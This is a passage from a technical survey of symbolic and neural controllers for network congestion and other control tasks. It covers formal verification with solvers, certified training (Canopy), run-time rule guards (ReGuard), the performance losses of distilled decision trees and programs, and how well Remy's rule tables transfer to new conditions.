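A proof is useful only if the researchers specify the right property. They required CCmatic's rules to avoid large losses once the sender had settled, but one of those rules, cc_probe_drain, still lost many packets at regular intervals in tests. The property allowed large losses whenever they helped the sender narrow down the capacity, and cc_probe_drain narrowed it down again, with new losses, each time its old measurements expired.

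When the researchers closed this loophole, CCmatic searched about 100 million candidates and found none that worked. This led them to prove that, when the queue holds less than *D* seconds of data, every algorithm must choose between speeding up quickly and limiting its losses. Jitter can hide any delay that such a short queue causes, so the sender has to cause losses to find the link's capacity. An algorithm that keeps its losses below a fixed number of packets takes time proportional to the capacity to reach full speed, and one that speeds up faster has losses that grow with the capacity. The ten-packet queue on the example link is this short even if jitter is only 5 milliseconds.

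### Proofs for distilled and generated controllers

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of this kind for a distilled congestion controller or one written by a language model. The papers on SymbolicPCC, GenCC and *CCA Reimagined* contain none, and PolicySmith's programs passed only the kernel's eBPF checker. Arun's overview of this line of work lists handwritten algorithms and ones that CCmatic found.

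Some rules are much harder to verify than others, because Z3 works best when variables appear only in weighted sums. The toy tree meets this condition, because its thresholds and percentage changes are fixed numbers. The toy formula doesn't, because it multiplies the rate by the latency ratio, and both can change. SymbolicPCC's search also allowed powers, logarithms, sines and division between variables. An engineer can replace such operations with a lookup table, as CCAC did for one multiplication in Copa. In FRCC, Z3 timed out on the main window rule, which includes division, so the paper's jitter proof uses a simpler rule than its Linux code does.

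Memory adds more unknowns, since a proof has to allow for every value the sender might have stored. SymbolicPCC's recovery flag adds little because it has only two values. A history of ten round trips, like the one PolicySmith's programs can use, takes up half of a 20-step run. The lowest round-trip time ever seen is especially hard to handle because it may come from any point in the past. CCAC's analysis of Copa avoids the problem by assuming the sender knows this number, but a 1-millisecond error in it caused the Copa sender to fail in the starvation test. A separate proof shows that CCmatic's guarantees still hold when the sender uses the lowest time seen so far.

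A tree's size matters because the number of cases can multiply at every step, as it does with boxes of states. Over ten steps, a tree with three leaves has about 59,000 possible sequences of leaves, while one with 2,000 leaves has about 10³³. Longer runs also increase computing time. In CCmatic's simplest search, lengthening the runs from 5 round trips to 11 made each pass through the loop take about 140 times as long.

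These proofs treat all quantities as exact real numbers, while programs round them. A proof that includes rounding needs integer variables or a model of floating-point arithmetic, and integer variables are harder for the solver.

A proof may still be possible for a small distilled tree with simple thresholds and fixed percentage changes. Such a tree would fit CCAC's format about as well as AIMD does, so the proof is probably missing because nobody has tried to write one.

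## Can the neural network be verified or guarded instead?

A proof about a distilled tree covers only the tree, which may perform worse than the network it came from. The main objection to replacement is that if engineers could verify the network itself, they would have little reason to replace it, except on hardware too slow to run it. The objection is serious because networks that control traffic are tiny compared with those that recognise images, and solvers can sometimes verify networks of that size.

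### From a network to a set of constraints

Most verifiers work on networks made of *ReLU* units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A toy policy with two of these units takes the latency ratio *q* and computes an action *a*. The sender speeds up if *a* is positive and slows down if it is negative:

*h*₁ = max(0, *q* − 1), *h*₂ = max(0, *q* − 2), *a* = 0.2 − *h*₁ + 3*h*₂.

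Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the sender never speeds up while *q* is between 1.25 and 3. The solver looks for the opposite, a value of *q* in that range with *a* above zero. Once it assumes which units are active (have a positive sum), all the formulas become linear:

- If only *h*₁ is active, *q* is at most 2 and *a* = 1.2 − *q*, which is never above −0.05. There is no solution.
- If both units are active, *q* is above 2 and *a* = 2*q* − 4.8, which is positive above 2.4. At *q* = 2.5, for example, *a* is 0.2.
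- If *h*₁ is inactive, *q* is at most 1, which is outside the range.

The property fails because this policy speeds up on a badly congested link, but it holds for values of *q* from 1.25 to 2.2.

SMT solvers branch on such cases. Mixed-integer solvers give each unit an extra variable that can only be 0 or 1. Other verifiers calculate the range of values each unit can take, which is faster but less exact. For *q* between 1.25 and 2.2, *h*₁ lies between 0.25 and 1.2 and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.2, so *a* lies between −1 and 0.55. The upper limit is too high because it combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂, which never occur together. If the verifier splits the range at *q* = 2 and repeats the calculation, the upper limits for the two parts are −0.05 and −0.2, which proves the property.

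A network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Verifying it is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) notes that checking *t* decisions in a row takes *t* copies of the network, so there are up to 2^(*tn*) combinations. A ReLU network with 48 units, as many as Aurora has, could have up to 2⁴⁸⁰ combinations over ten decisions, compared with about 59,000 for a tree with three leaves.

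Networks with memory, such as the original RL-CC, are even harder to verify. Marzari and colleagues explain that the actions of these networks depend on a hidden state, and that a verifier can't easily determine which hidden states could occur in a real run. The verifier may therefore report failures that could never happen.

### whiRL: several decisions under chosen conditions

Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL, a tool that checks learned controllers, and applied it to Aurora, Pensieve and a job scheduler. The user supplies the network, a condition on its inputs and a description of the bad output. Zangooei and colleagues give the example of checking that Pensieve never chooses 4,300 kbps when the buffer holds at most one segment of video and recent throughput equals a given low value.

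whiRL can also follow a controller over several steps. The user then specifies the starting states and which states can follow which. This is easier for controllers that take a history as input, because most of the old measurements reappear at the next step and only the newest are free to vary. A user can ask, for instance, whether a sender could keep its rate too low for several intervals in a row although conditions are excellent. Eliyahu and colleagues proved some natural requirements of the three systems and found concrete violations of others.

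Zangooei and colleagues object that such checks cover only individual points that a person has to pick. Picking them well is difficult in reinforcement learning because there is no list of correct actions to compare against. Their tool, diffRL, covers far more inputs, but it checks only one decision at a time, so it doesn't do everything whiRL does.

### diffRL: two copies of the same network

The properties that diffRL checks have the form

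for every *x* in *X* and every allowed *s*: *f*(π(*x*), π(*x* + *s*)) ≤ *d*,

where π is the policy, *x* is a set of measurements from the range *X*, *s* is a small change to them and *d* is a tolerance. To express "more loss must not raise the rate", the user lets *s* add up to ε to the loss measurements and nothing to the others, and sets *f*(*y*, *z*) = *z* − *y*, the increase in the action. For *robustness*, the requirement that small measurement errors must not change the action much, *s* may move every input by up to ε in either direction, and *f* is |*y* − *z*|.

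The solver receives two copies of the network with identical weights. The first copy's input can be any *x* in *X*, and the second copy's input is *x* + *s*. Nobody needs to know the right action for any *x*, because the property only compares the two copies' actions. However, the solver has to handle twice as many units.

Pensieve computes a score for each of its six bitrates and picks the highest, so diffRL checks one forbidden pair of bitrates at a time. One property is that higher measured throughput must not lead to a bitrate three or more steps lower on the list. That gives six pairs to check, such as a drop from 4,300 to 1,200 kbps. A policy that dropped from 4,300 to 1,850 kbps when throughput improved would pass.

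All the tests used an ε of 0.01 and a 600-second time limit per query. The solvers settled most of the Pensieve queries when every input was limited to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but many more queries timed out with the full ranges. The trained network still violated the throughput property in a few cases, and further training sometimes made it violate a property that had held earlier.

Pensieve has 25 inputs, so the middle 80% of each input's range covers only 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%, of the volume of possible inputs.

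Smaller networks were easier to verify. Reducing the width of Pensieve's layers from 128 to 64 units cut its parameter count from 103,174 to 27,142. The smaller network earned nearly the same reward, and the solvers left about 45% fewer queries undecided. An engineer who wants a verifiable controller might therefore try shrinking the network before replacing it.

Aurora's original units use a smooth curve that many verifiers can't handle, so Zangooei and colleagues checked a retrained version with ReLU units. This version uses measurements from three intervals instead of ten but has about 34,000 weights, compared with 1,488 in the original. Under the first property, a slightly higher share of acknowledged packets (that is, less loss) must not switch the preferred action from raising the rate by at least 0.6% to cutting it by at least 0.6%, given Aurora's usual step size. The second property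 applies the same rule when delay falls, and the third covers small errors in all the measurements.

Over the middle 70% of each range, all three solvers proved all three properties. Over the full ranges, two solvers timed out, and the third, a mixed-integer solver, found violations of every property. The successful proofs may exclude ordinary conditions such as an empty queue, which gives the lowest possible latency ratio of 1, and a loss-free interval, which is also at the end of its range. If the ranges start at these limits, trimming 15% from each end removes both. The violations may be less serious than they look, because the solver can combine measurements that would rarely follow one another on a real link.

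The most striking failure was in CMARS, which divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. With hardly any traffic, one version allocated 3 of 30 units of capacity, but it allocated 29 after a change of at most 0.001 in its inputs. This network has only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the mixed-integer solver settled every query about it. With 15 possible allocations, a network with a third hidden layer had substantially more violations and more time-outs.

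A single counterexample doesn't show how large the faulty region is. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map the whole region. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. A sampling method covered 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%, but its guarantee is only statistical.

A tree can fail these tests too. A quick read shows that the toy tree from the first section satisfies the loss and delay properties, but it fails the robustness test. If the latency ratio moves from 1.249 to 1.251, the action changes from a 2% increase to a 5% cut. Replacing a network with a tree makes such a jump easy to find but doesn't remove it. Passing the tests also doesn't make a controller good. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that always keeps the same rate passes all of them.

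### Canopy: a verifier in the training loop

When a network fails a check, engineers can retrain it and hope that the next version passes. Canopy makes the check part of the training. The figures below come from *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), which described an early version of Canopy. The final version, *Canopy*, appeared at the EuroSys conference in 2026.

Canopy is built on Orca, whose neural network can multiply the window that CUBIC computes by a factor between a quarter and four. Yang and colleagues found that noise of up to 5% in the delay measurements could make Orca keep a small window on an underused link. In a separate run, without noise, CUBIC computed a window of more than 100 packets, but the network kept cutting it to fewer than 50.

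They therefore trained one version of the controller for good performance and another for robustness. With queueing delay scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the requirements are:

- Performance: if the recent delays were all at least 0.75, the window must not grow. If they were all at most 0.25, it must not shrink.
- Robustness: an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

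At each training step, the verifier pushes a range of delays through the network and obtains a range of possible window changes. If that range lies entirely within the permitted one, the calculation is a proof, which Yang and colleagues call a *certificate*. A plain pass or fail would teach the network little, so Canopy uses the share of the computed range that the property permits. If the window might change by anything from −6 to +2 packets and must not grow, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. Training then maximises

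(1 − λ) × Orca's reward + λ × the verifier's score,

with λ = 0.25 in the version that did best. To get tighter results, the verifier cuts the range of delays into five pieces during training and 50 during testing.

The trained network doesn't satisfy the properties everywhere. In tests on 22 traces of changing capacity, the performance version had a complete certificate on 50% to 66% of steps for the high-delay rule and 62% to 71% for the low-delay rule. Orca's shares were about a sixth to a half as large. For robustness, the other version had a complete certificate on 44% to 70% of steps, and Orca on less than 5%. A step without a certificate may still satisfy the property, because the computed ranges are wider than the true ones. Each certificate covers only changes in delay, with throughput, loss and the other inputs fixed at the values measured at that moment.

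In practice, the change in training cut 95th-percentile delay by 7% to 38% relative to Orca with short queues and by 29% to 78% with long ones. Link utilisation was slightly higher than Orca's with short queues, but 7.5% lower with long queues and very variable capacity. Noise in the delay measurements reduced Orca's utilisation by up to 18% and that of the robustness version by at most 2%. This fits Canopy's good results in the CCLab tests.

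The main drawback is that verification made training almost five times slower. A larger λ also made the controller more cautious. With λ at 0.75, delays fell by a further 42% and utilisation by 10%.

During ordinary training, Orca's score on the properties fell as its reward rose, so more of the same training would not have fixed the problem. VESPA also uses a verifier to guide retraining, but its proofs cover a tree's behavior over many steps and need a model of the environment. Canopy has no model of the network path, so jitter can mislead even a perfectly certified controller, as it does the toy tree.

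### ReGuard: rules for risky states

A *run-time guard* leaves the neural network unchanged and corrects some of its actions during use. The strict form, *shielding*, uses a model of the environment to reject any action that could lead to an unsafe state. Marzari and colleagues report that shielding has been demonstrated mainly in small settings with a limited number of distinct states, unlike a shared internet path.

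ReGuard does without such a model. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, begin by searching for conditions in which a controller does much worse than it could. They measure this by its *regret*,

regret = reward of the best reference policy − reward of the controller,

with both running under the same conditions. A dead link produces little regret, because every policy does badly on it. For Sage, the reference is whichever of BBR, CUBIC and the older NewReno does best. The search program, itself a reinforcement learner, changes the link's capacity, delay and loss step by step to make the regret as large as possible.

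It found conditions in which Sage performed 64% worse than the reference and a load balancer called Park 43% worse. On ordinary traffic the gaps were 1.7% and 0.3%. Pensieve's gap, reported on a logarithmic scale, was more than 5,000 times its ordinary size. Even on ordinary traffic, the best of three handwritten algorithms slightly outperformed Sage, but an operator can't know in advance which of the three will be best.

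To build the guard, ReGuard compares what the controller and the successful reference did in these runs, and learns rules that say "back off" or "push harder". When no rule applies, the network's action stands. The rules are readable. One of Sage's says, in effect:

```
if loss is in its top 5%
   and the round-trip time is in its lowest 25%
   and the delivery rate is in its lowest 10%:
       push harder
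```

The percentages refer to values seen on ordinary traffic. ReGuard then searches again for bad conditions with the guard switched on, and learns a new set of rules from all the data so far.

The first set of rules removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. Repeating the search shows how much was left for the guarded controllers:

| Controller | Gap without guard | After one round | After two | After three |
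|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Park | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

(Park's unguarded gap was lower in this experiment than in the first.) On ordinary traffic, the first set of rules reduced the gaps by 19% to 36%, so the guard didn't hurt performance there. Retraining the networks on difficult conditions did much worse on ordinary traffic and made Sage's gap there about 15 times as large. The rules' benefit varied widely on difficult conditions found by other search methods. They removed 90% to 99% of Sage's gap on two such collections, but only 22% of Pensieve's on one and 36% of Park's on another.

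Hè and colleagues prove that the scenario ReGuard returns is close to the worst one if the search and the reference policy are both close to optimal, but nobody knows how close they are. The scenario does show that the worst case is at least this bad, which is useful to an operator, but a safety guarantee would have to limit how bad the worst case can be. The small gaps in the table likewise show only that the same search no longer found anything much worse.

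The reference can also be a poor model to copy. In one run, the link's capacity fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, and Sage's window averaged 19 packets over the next second while BBR's averaged 1,097. If the link was still at 5 Mbps, 1,097 packets would take over two and a half seconds to get through, so Sage's smaller window was reasonable. Sage's clearer fault was its slow recovery when full capacity returned after the longest such drop. Its window took 1.85 seconds to pass 100 packets, while BBR's passed 1,000 within 0.95 seconds.

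The rule quoted above has a similar problem. If several senders overload the example link, which has a ten-packet queue, each may see high loss and a low delivery rate, but little extra delay because the queue is so short. The rule would then make them all send faster. Hè and colleagues left fairness between senders to future work, so they would not have found this problem in their tests. An engineer can spot the risk by reading the rule, though.

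### Checking, guarding or replacing

The table compares these methods with CCmatic's handful of if/else rules, the best example so far of a symbolic controller with proofs about its behaviour.

| Method | What the proof covers | Size of network | Cost in performance | What runs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diffRL | one decision, over a range of inputs | up to about 103,000 weights, with many time-outs | none if the network passes | the network |
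| Canopy | one decision, on roughly half to two-thirds of steps | two layers of 256 units | up to 7.5% lower utilisation than Orca | CUBIC and the network |
| ReGuard | a minimum size for the worst failure | any, since it only runs the network | none found on ordinary traffic | the network and the rules |
| CCmatic | utilisation, delay and loss over whole runs, on every path in a model | no network | no comparison with a network | a few lines of code |

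None of the three network methods proves that a sender will keep a link busy or its queue short. Such a proof would require many linked copies of the network and a path model like CCAC's, and the solvers already time out on two copies without a path model. A short symbolic rule is a much better candidate for this kind of guarantee, but only if a search designed the rule to be provable. Distilled congestion controllers have no such proofs yet, so an engineer who replaces a network with a distilled tree today gains readability and speed, but only the prospect of a proof.

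On the open internet, computation time doesn't rule out guarding a neural network. Sage uses 41% of its 10-millisecond decision interval, and ReGuard's rules raise this to about 50%. On NVIDIA's network cards, the neural network was too slow on its own, and neither a certificate nor a guard would have made it faster.

If an engineer only wants to rule out particular bad decisions, a guard can sometimes guarantee this without any analysis of the network. For example, Canopy's high-delay rule requires that the window not grow after a run of high delays. One line of code after the network can enforce this for any network, whatever its size, by capping the new window at the old one in that situation. The cap may reduce throughput if the network was right to speed up, which is a reason to train the network to follow the rule as well. A guard can't guarantee robustness to measurement errors in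 this way, because it receives the same faulty measurement as the network and can't determine what the action would have been without the error.

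## How much performance does a symbolic controller give up?

On simple control tasks, a decision tree or formula usually earns about as much return as the neural network it replaces, but it can lose half the return on simulated robots with several joints. The losses in networking have been small so far. Metis's trees lost less than 2%, and the plain version of SymbolicPCC followed a changing link somewhat less closely than Aurora. Results in driving, robotics, heating and traffic lights vary more, which makes the causes of the losses clearer.

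### Early results, 2018 to 2021

Much of the early evidence comes from TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural driver and then searched for a short program that imitates it. The programs combine if/else tests with PID controllers, which engineers have used for decades. A PID controller adds up three terms: the current distance from a target, the sum of recent distances and the latest change. One program for the accelerator does roughly this:

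```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line: target = 0.44
else: target = 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 * (target - engine speed)
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five distances from the target)
             + 48.79 * (previous engine speed - engine speed)
```

On the easier of two tracks, the network averaged 54.3 seconds per lap and the program averaged 61.6, 13% longer. On the harder track, Aalborg, the network took 109.7 seconds and the program took 158.9, 45% longer. The accelerator program uses only two of the 29 available sensors, and neither detects upcoming bends, which may explain part of the gap. The program steered much more smoothly than the network, though.

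Programs without the if/else tests were just as fast on the easier track and only 4% slower on Aalborg. The teacher mattered much more. Without one, the search found a program that took 127 seconds per lap on the easier track, but in the 12 hours allowed it found none that could finish Aalborg.

A program that copies a bad driver will also drive badly. PROPEL, which Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) presented in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore improves the teacher and the student in turn:

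1. Start with a simple handwritten controller.
2. Add a neural network's correction to the controller's output, and train the network by reinforcement learning.
3. Fit a new program or tree to the combined driver, using a DAgger loop.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new program or tree.

The table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash.

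| Track | Neural driver | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24%) | 93.7 (4%) | 78.3 (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28%) | 119.2 (4%) | 79.4 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 (40%) | 147.3 (12%) | 109.8 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | mostly crashed (68%) | 124.6 (16%) | 118.8 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | mostly crashed (92%) | 256.6 (16%) | 236.0 (36%) |

On the three tracks that the neural network usually finished, the programs were 19% to 46% slower than the network. The trees were about as fast as the network on G-Track, 12% faster on E-Road and 9% slower on Aalborg.

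The handwritten controller that PROPEL started from contributed a lot to the low crash rates. It never crashed, although it took two to four times as long per lap as the neural driver. When PROPEL started from the neural driver instead, it failed on several tracks. Trees and programs that directly copied the neural driver crashed exactly as often as it did.

The formulas in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) did better than the TORCS programs. The method uses a neural network to write candidate formulas, and training favours the best candidates over the average one. For machines with several controls, it starts from a trained network and replaces one control at a time with a formula. Across eight standard tasks, the formulas had a better average rank and average return than seven reinforcement learning algorithms. These averages can hide losses on some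 tasks, but the result shows that a short formula can compete with a network when the search optimises the return directly.

### Larger comparisons

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled publicly available neural teachers into about 40,000 students. The students were weighted sums, ordinary decision trees, *oblique* trees (whose tests can combine several inputs) and neural networks with at most 16 units per layer. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games whose inputs were object positions instead of pixels.

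The students almost always matched their teachers on the classic problems, but on average they fell short on the robots and the Atari games. Small networks did best on the classic problems, and trees did best on the Atari games. None of the students could solve Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs and 18 actions.

A controller can also count as "solving" a task with a return well below a neural network's. Kohler and colleagues consider HalfCheetah, a running-robot task, solved at a return of 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's neural teacher achieved.

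Ringer and Tokic compared teachers with unpruned trees of up to 1,024 leaves on ten tasks. On three of the four tasks with a short list of actions, such as "push left" and "push right", the trees came within 3% of their teachers, and on the fourth the tree did better. The other six tasks need graded forces:

| Task | Inputs | Forces to set | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
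| Mountain car | 2 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 | −174 | −207 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 355 | 355 |
| Moon landing | 8 | 2 | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree lost 44% of the return on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. The differences on the pendulum and moon-landing tasks were small compared with the variation between runs.

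### Heating and traffic lights

Results from buildings conflict. In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a decision tree heated a home about as comfortably as model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the house, but cost slightly more. Reinforcement learning did much worse. Over a week, it caused extra discomfort equivalent to three and a half hours per day at 1°C outside the comfortable range. The tree keeps the room at about 21.2°C, just above the lower limit of 21°C for occupied hours. When such a simple rule is nearly optimal, a symbolic controller gives up little performance.

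In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), by contrast, the neural controller that decided when to charge and discharge a battery earned more than the trees distilled from it. The network uses forecasts of demand and prices, which the simplified tree doesn't use. The researchers conclude that the trees can't replace the network, although one tree did better than the building's existing controller.

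π-Light (2024) and *SymLight* (2025) search for traffic signal rules by trying them out in simulation, without a teacher. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PPL-TSC, which uses a teacher. A language model writes a formula that scores each *phase*, a set of directions that can have a green light together. Each junction also has its own fixed bonus or penalty for each phase, chosen to match the teacher's decisions as often as possible. The phase with the highest total score gets the green light.

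At one junction in Hangzhou, a phase's score rises with its total pressure (how much longer the queues are before the junction than after it) and with the pressure in its most congested direction. The current phase gets a small bonus, which prevents needless switching. Average travel time was 84 seconds with this controller, 86 with the neural teacher and 104 with MaxPressure, a classic handwritten rule also based on pressure.

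The full test covered five teachers on seven road networks, with five traffic patterns per network, for 35 cases per teacher. EcoLight can normally only keep the current phase or switch to the next one. It appears twice because the researchers also built students that could choose any phase.

| Teacher | Fidelity | Average travel time saved by the student | Cases where the student was at least as good |
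|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 71% | 11.5% | 17 |
| FRAP | 63% | 11.8% | 24 |
| MPLight | 73% | 0.5% | 21 |
| TinyLight | 64% | −8.4% | 21 |
| EcoLight, keep or switch | 84% | −18.1% | 15 |
| EcoLight, any phase | 48% | 22.7% | 30 |

These averages depend heavily on a few extreme cases. The CoLight students saved 11.5% on average even though they did worse than their teacher in 18 of the 35 cases. The search also chose formulas partly by their travel times in the same simulated environment that produced these results, which favours the students. Still, the formulas roughly kept up with most of the teachers and need far less computation. A student of FRAP needs about 80 arithmetic operations per decision, while FRAP needs 184,000.

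### What causes the losses

**Slanted boundaries.** An ordinary decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, so its boundaries all run parallel to the axes. Suppose a lander should brake whenever its speed exceeds its height, with both scaled from 0 to 1. The correct boundary is a diagonal line, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase. If the tree divides speed into *n* equal bands and uses the best height threshold in each, it has 2*n* leaves and picks the wrong action in 1/(4*n*) of the input space. The error is therefore 5% with 10 leaves and 1% with 50 leaves.

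An oblique tree can compare two variables in a single test, such as "speed − height > 0". *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that trees with such tests match the performance of their neural teachers, but it also cites user studies in which people found oblique trees harder to understand than ordinary ones.

A neural network that balances a pole can push very gently when the pole is almost upright. A decision tree that can only choose "push left" or "push right" pushes just as hard at a tilt of 0.1 degrees as at 5, so it overshoots and the pole keeps rocking. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore measures how far a tree-controlled pole strays from upright and how often the force changes direction.

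The problem grows quickly with the number of forces. One force with four possible levels needs only four different leaves, but six forces with four levels each have 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, four times as many as a tree with 1,024 leaves can output. A robot doesn't need every combination, because its joints move together, but the shortage of leaves probably still explains much of the loss on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Those two tasks also have the most inputs, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from each cause.

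A formula in each leaf gives smooth actions. *ORCAID* (2026) combines oblique tests with leaves that compute each action as a weighted sum of the inputs. PROPEL's PID programs for TORCS also produce smooth actions, but its trees drove faster on every track. Evidently, a smooth formula of the wrong shape can reduce performance more than stepped actions do.

A symbolic controller can lose performance when it has many raw inputs. Suppose a game has 20 moving objects, and the player should dodge if any of them is close. A tree that receives the 20 distances separately may need a test for each, but a tree that also receives the distance to the nearest object needs only one. This is why Farooq and Iqbal's designed features raised the fidelity of their drone trees from 78% to 98%. Extra inputs also make the search for a formula harder. Xie and colleagues attribute their poor results with TinyLight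 to its larger set of inputs, which gave the search more formulas to try than its budget allowed.

A symbolic controller can perform worse if it lacks memory. For example, a controller that heats a room to 22°C and then keeps the heater off until the room cools to 20°C has to store whether the heater is on, just as the toy program in the first section stores whether it is emptying the queue. Storing the previous action is enough.

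Remembering one value can also help a lot in harder tasks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) compares policies for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up markers. On small grids, a plain neural network that also received its previous action scored perfectly on four of five tasks, compared with one for a network with a learned memory and two for programs found by an earlier search method. A tree could use the previous action as an input just as easily.

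Symbolic controllers also have difficulty looking ahead. *SignalClaw* (2026), which evolves readable traffic-signal rules with a language model, lists this as a remaining weakness compared with reinforcement learning. For example, clearing a queue now may stop it from blocking the previous junction 30 seconds later. A rule can account for this only if one of its inputs indicates where the queue is heading.

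A tree small enough for people to read has few leaves, so it has to treat many different situations alike. The best small tree may therefore need a different strategy from the network's. Suppose a network steers a robot through a narrow gap by making dozens of fine corrections. A five-leaf tree that copies the network will steer the robot towards the gap and into the wall, while the best five-leaf tree would take the long way round. *SPOT* (2025) calls this the *imitation gap* and argues that optimising the small tree directly can work better than copying the network. PROPEL narrows the gap by keeping the teacher policy close to what the symbolic student can express. Making a controller easier to verify can also lower its return, as happened when VESPA retrained its CartPole trees for longer proofs.

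### Why high fidelity can go with a low return

Fidelity weights all decisions equally, although a few may determine the outcome of a run. Bastani and colleagues constructed a corridor in which a student policy that erred only at the turn earned no reward.

In *ReShap* (2026), a decision tree for a moon-landing task agreed with its neural teacher in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the teacher's return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and picks the action with the highest result, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198% of the teacher's return. Its decision boundaries can slant, which may have helped it in the states that mattered. With a different teacher on the same task, logistic regression kept 99% of the return and the tree kept 82%. But on two Atari games, the trees kept almost all of the return and logistic regression usually kept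 less.

The traffic results show the same mismatch. The student with the highest fidelity, EcoLight's keep-or-switch version, had the worst travel times. With only two actions, a student can easily match the teacher often, but one mistake can cause a long delay. If the controller switches too early at a four-phase junction, the waiting cars get another green light only after the other three phases have run.

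Xie and colleagues also tested a search that optimizes only for fidelity. They ran it on 175 combinations of teacher, road network and traffic pattern, with three ways of scoring the candidates.

| Candidates scored by | Fidelity | Average travel time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity only | 68% | −14.1% |
| Fidelity and travel time | 64% | 7.6% |
| Travel time only | 55% | 12.8% |

Raising fidelity by four percentage points made travel times much worse, so an engineer who only wants good traffic flow should score candidates by travel time. Fidelity still matters if the formula is supposed to explain what the network does.

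### How a student can beat its teacher

The simplest reason a student outscores its teacher is that the teacher is weak. On the moon-landing task with a fixed list of actions, Ringer and Tokic's teacher scored 149 and its tree scored 233. The usual mark for solving this task is 200, so only the tree solved it. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted. The student that earned 198% of its teacher's return in *ReShap* also had one of the weaker teachers, so a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean the controller is good.

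A coarse student can also remove some of its teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher brakes in nine of ten nearly identical states and mistakenly coasts in the other. A small tree puts all ten in one leaf and outputs the most common action, so it always brakes. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) deliberately removes this kind of inconsistency from a heating and cooling controller whose decisions are partly random. It chooses one fixed decision for each sampled input, fits a tree to those decisions, and then verifies the tree. Using the most common action helps only if the rare action is a mistake. If coasting was right in that one state, the tree has lost a useful exception.

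Some comparisons give the student an advantage unrelated to its symbolic form. The students that saved 22.7% over EcoLight could choose any phase, while their teacher could only keep the current phase or move to the next. A search that selects candidates by return also optimises return directly, which pure copying doesn't. Part of the winner's lead may also be luck, as with PolicySmith's caching rules. Kohler and colleagues guarded against this by running the best student of each form again on 100 new episodes and reporting only those results.

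## Does a symbolic controller work in conditions it was not built for?

Networks change after engineers build a controller for them. Links get faster, routes get longer and more senders share each link. *Transfer* is how well a policy works outside the conditions it was built or trained for, and many researchers expect short rules to transfer better than neural networks. A neural network with thousands of weights can memorise a separate response to each training link, and those responses may be useless on any other link. A tree with three leaves is too small to do that, so it can do well in training only if it captures something most of the links have in common.

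The rival view is that a policy's form matters less than its inputs, the range of conditions it was trained on, and whether it has memory. Two controllers from earlier sections fit this view. Aurora, a neural network trained on links of up to 6 Mbps, worked well at 30 Mbps, probably because its inputs are ratios that mean much the same at any speed. The toy formula is about as short as a rule can be, but it fails on any link with a very short queue.

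### Remy tables for narrow and broad ranges

Remy computes a rule table for whatever range of networks the user specifies, so researchers can widen the range and measure how much performance drops. *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* (Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues, 2014) did this for one condition at a time. It tested the tables in a different simulator from the one Remy used for its search, and compared them with a hypothetical protocol that has full information about the network and gives every sender its fair share without any queue. On a single 32 Mbps link that matched its design, a Remy table came within 5% of this ideal on throughput and within 10% on delay. Larger gaps in other tests therefore probably come from wrong assumptions about the network rather than a weak search.

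| Condition | Narrow table built for | Narrow table outside its range | Broad table built for | Price of the broad table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed | 22–44 Mbps | gets worse | 1–1,000 Mbps | up to 3% less throughput and 46% more queueing delay at 22–44 Mbps |
| Number of senders | 1–2 | with 100 senders, very long queues or repeated losses | 1–100 | lower throughput with few senders |
| Empty-path round trip | exactly 150 ms | much worse below 50 ms | 50–250 ms | apparently little |

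Designing the table for a wide range of link speeds sacrificed little performance. The broad table took much longer to compute, but it did at least as well as CUBIC at every speed from 1 to 1,000 Mbps.

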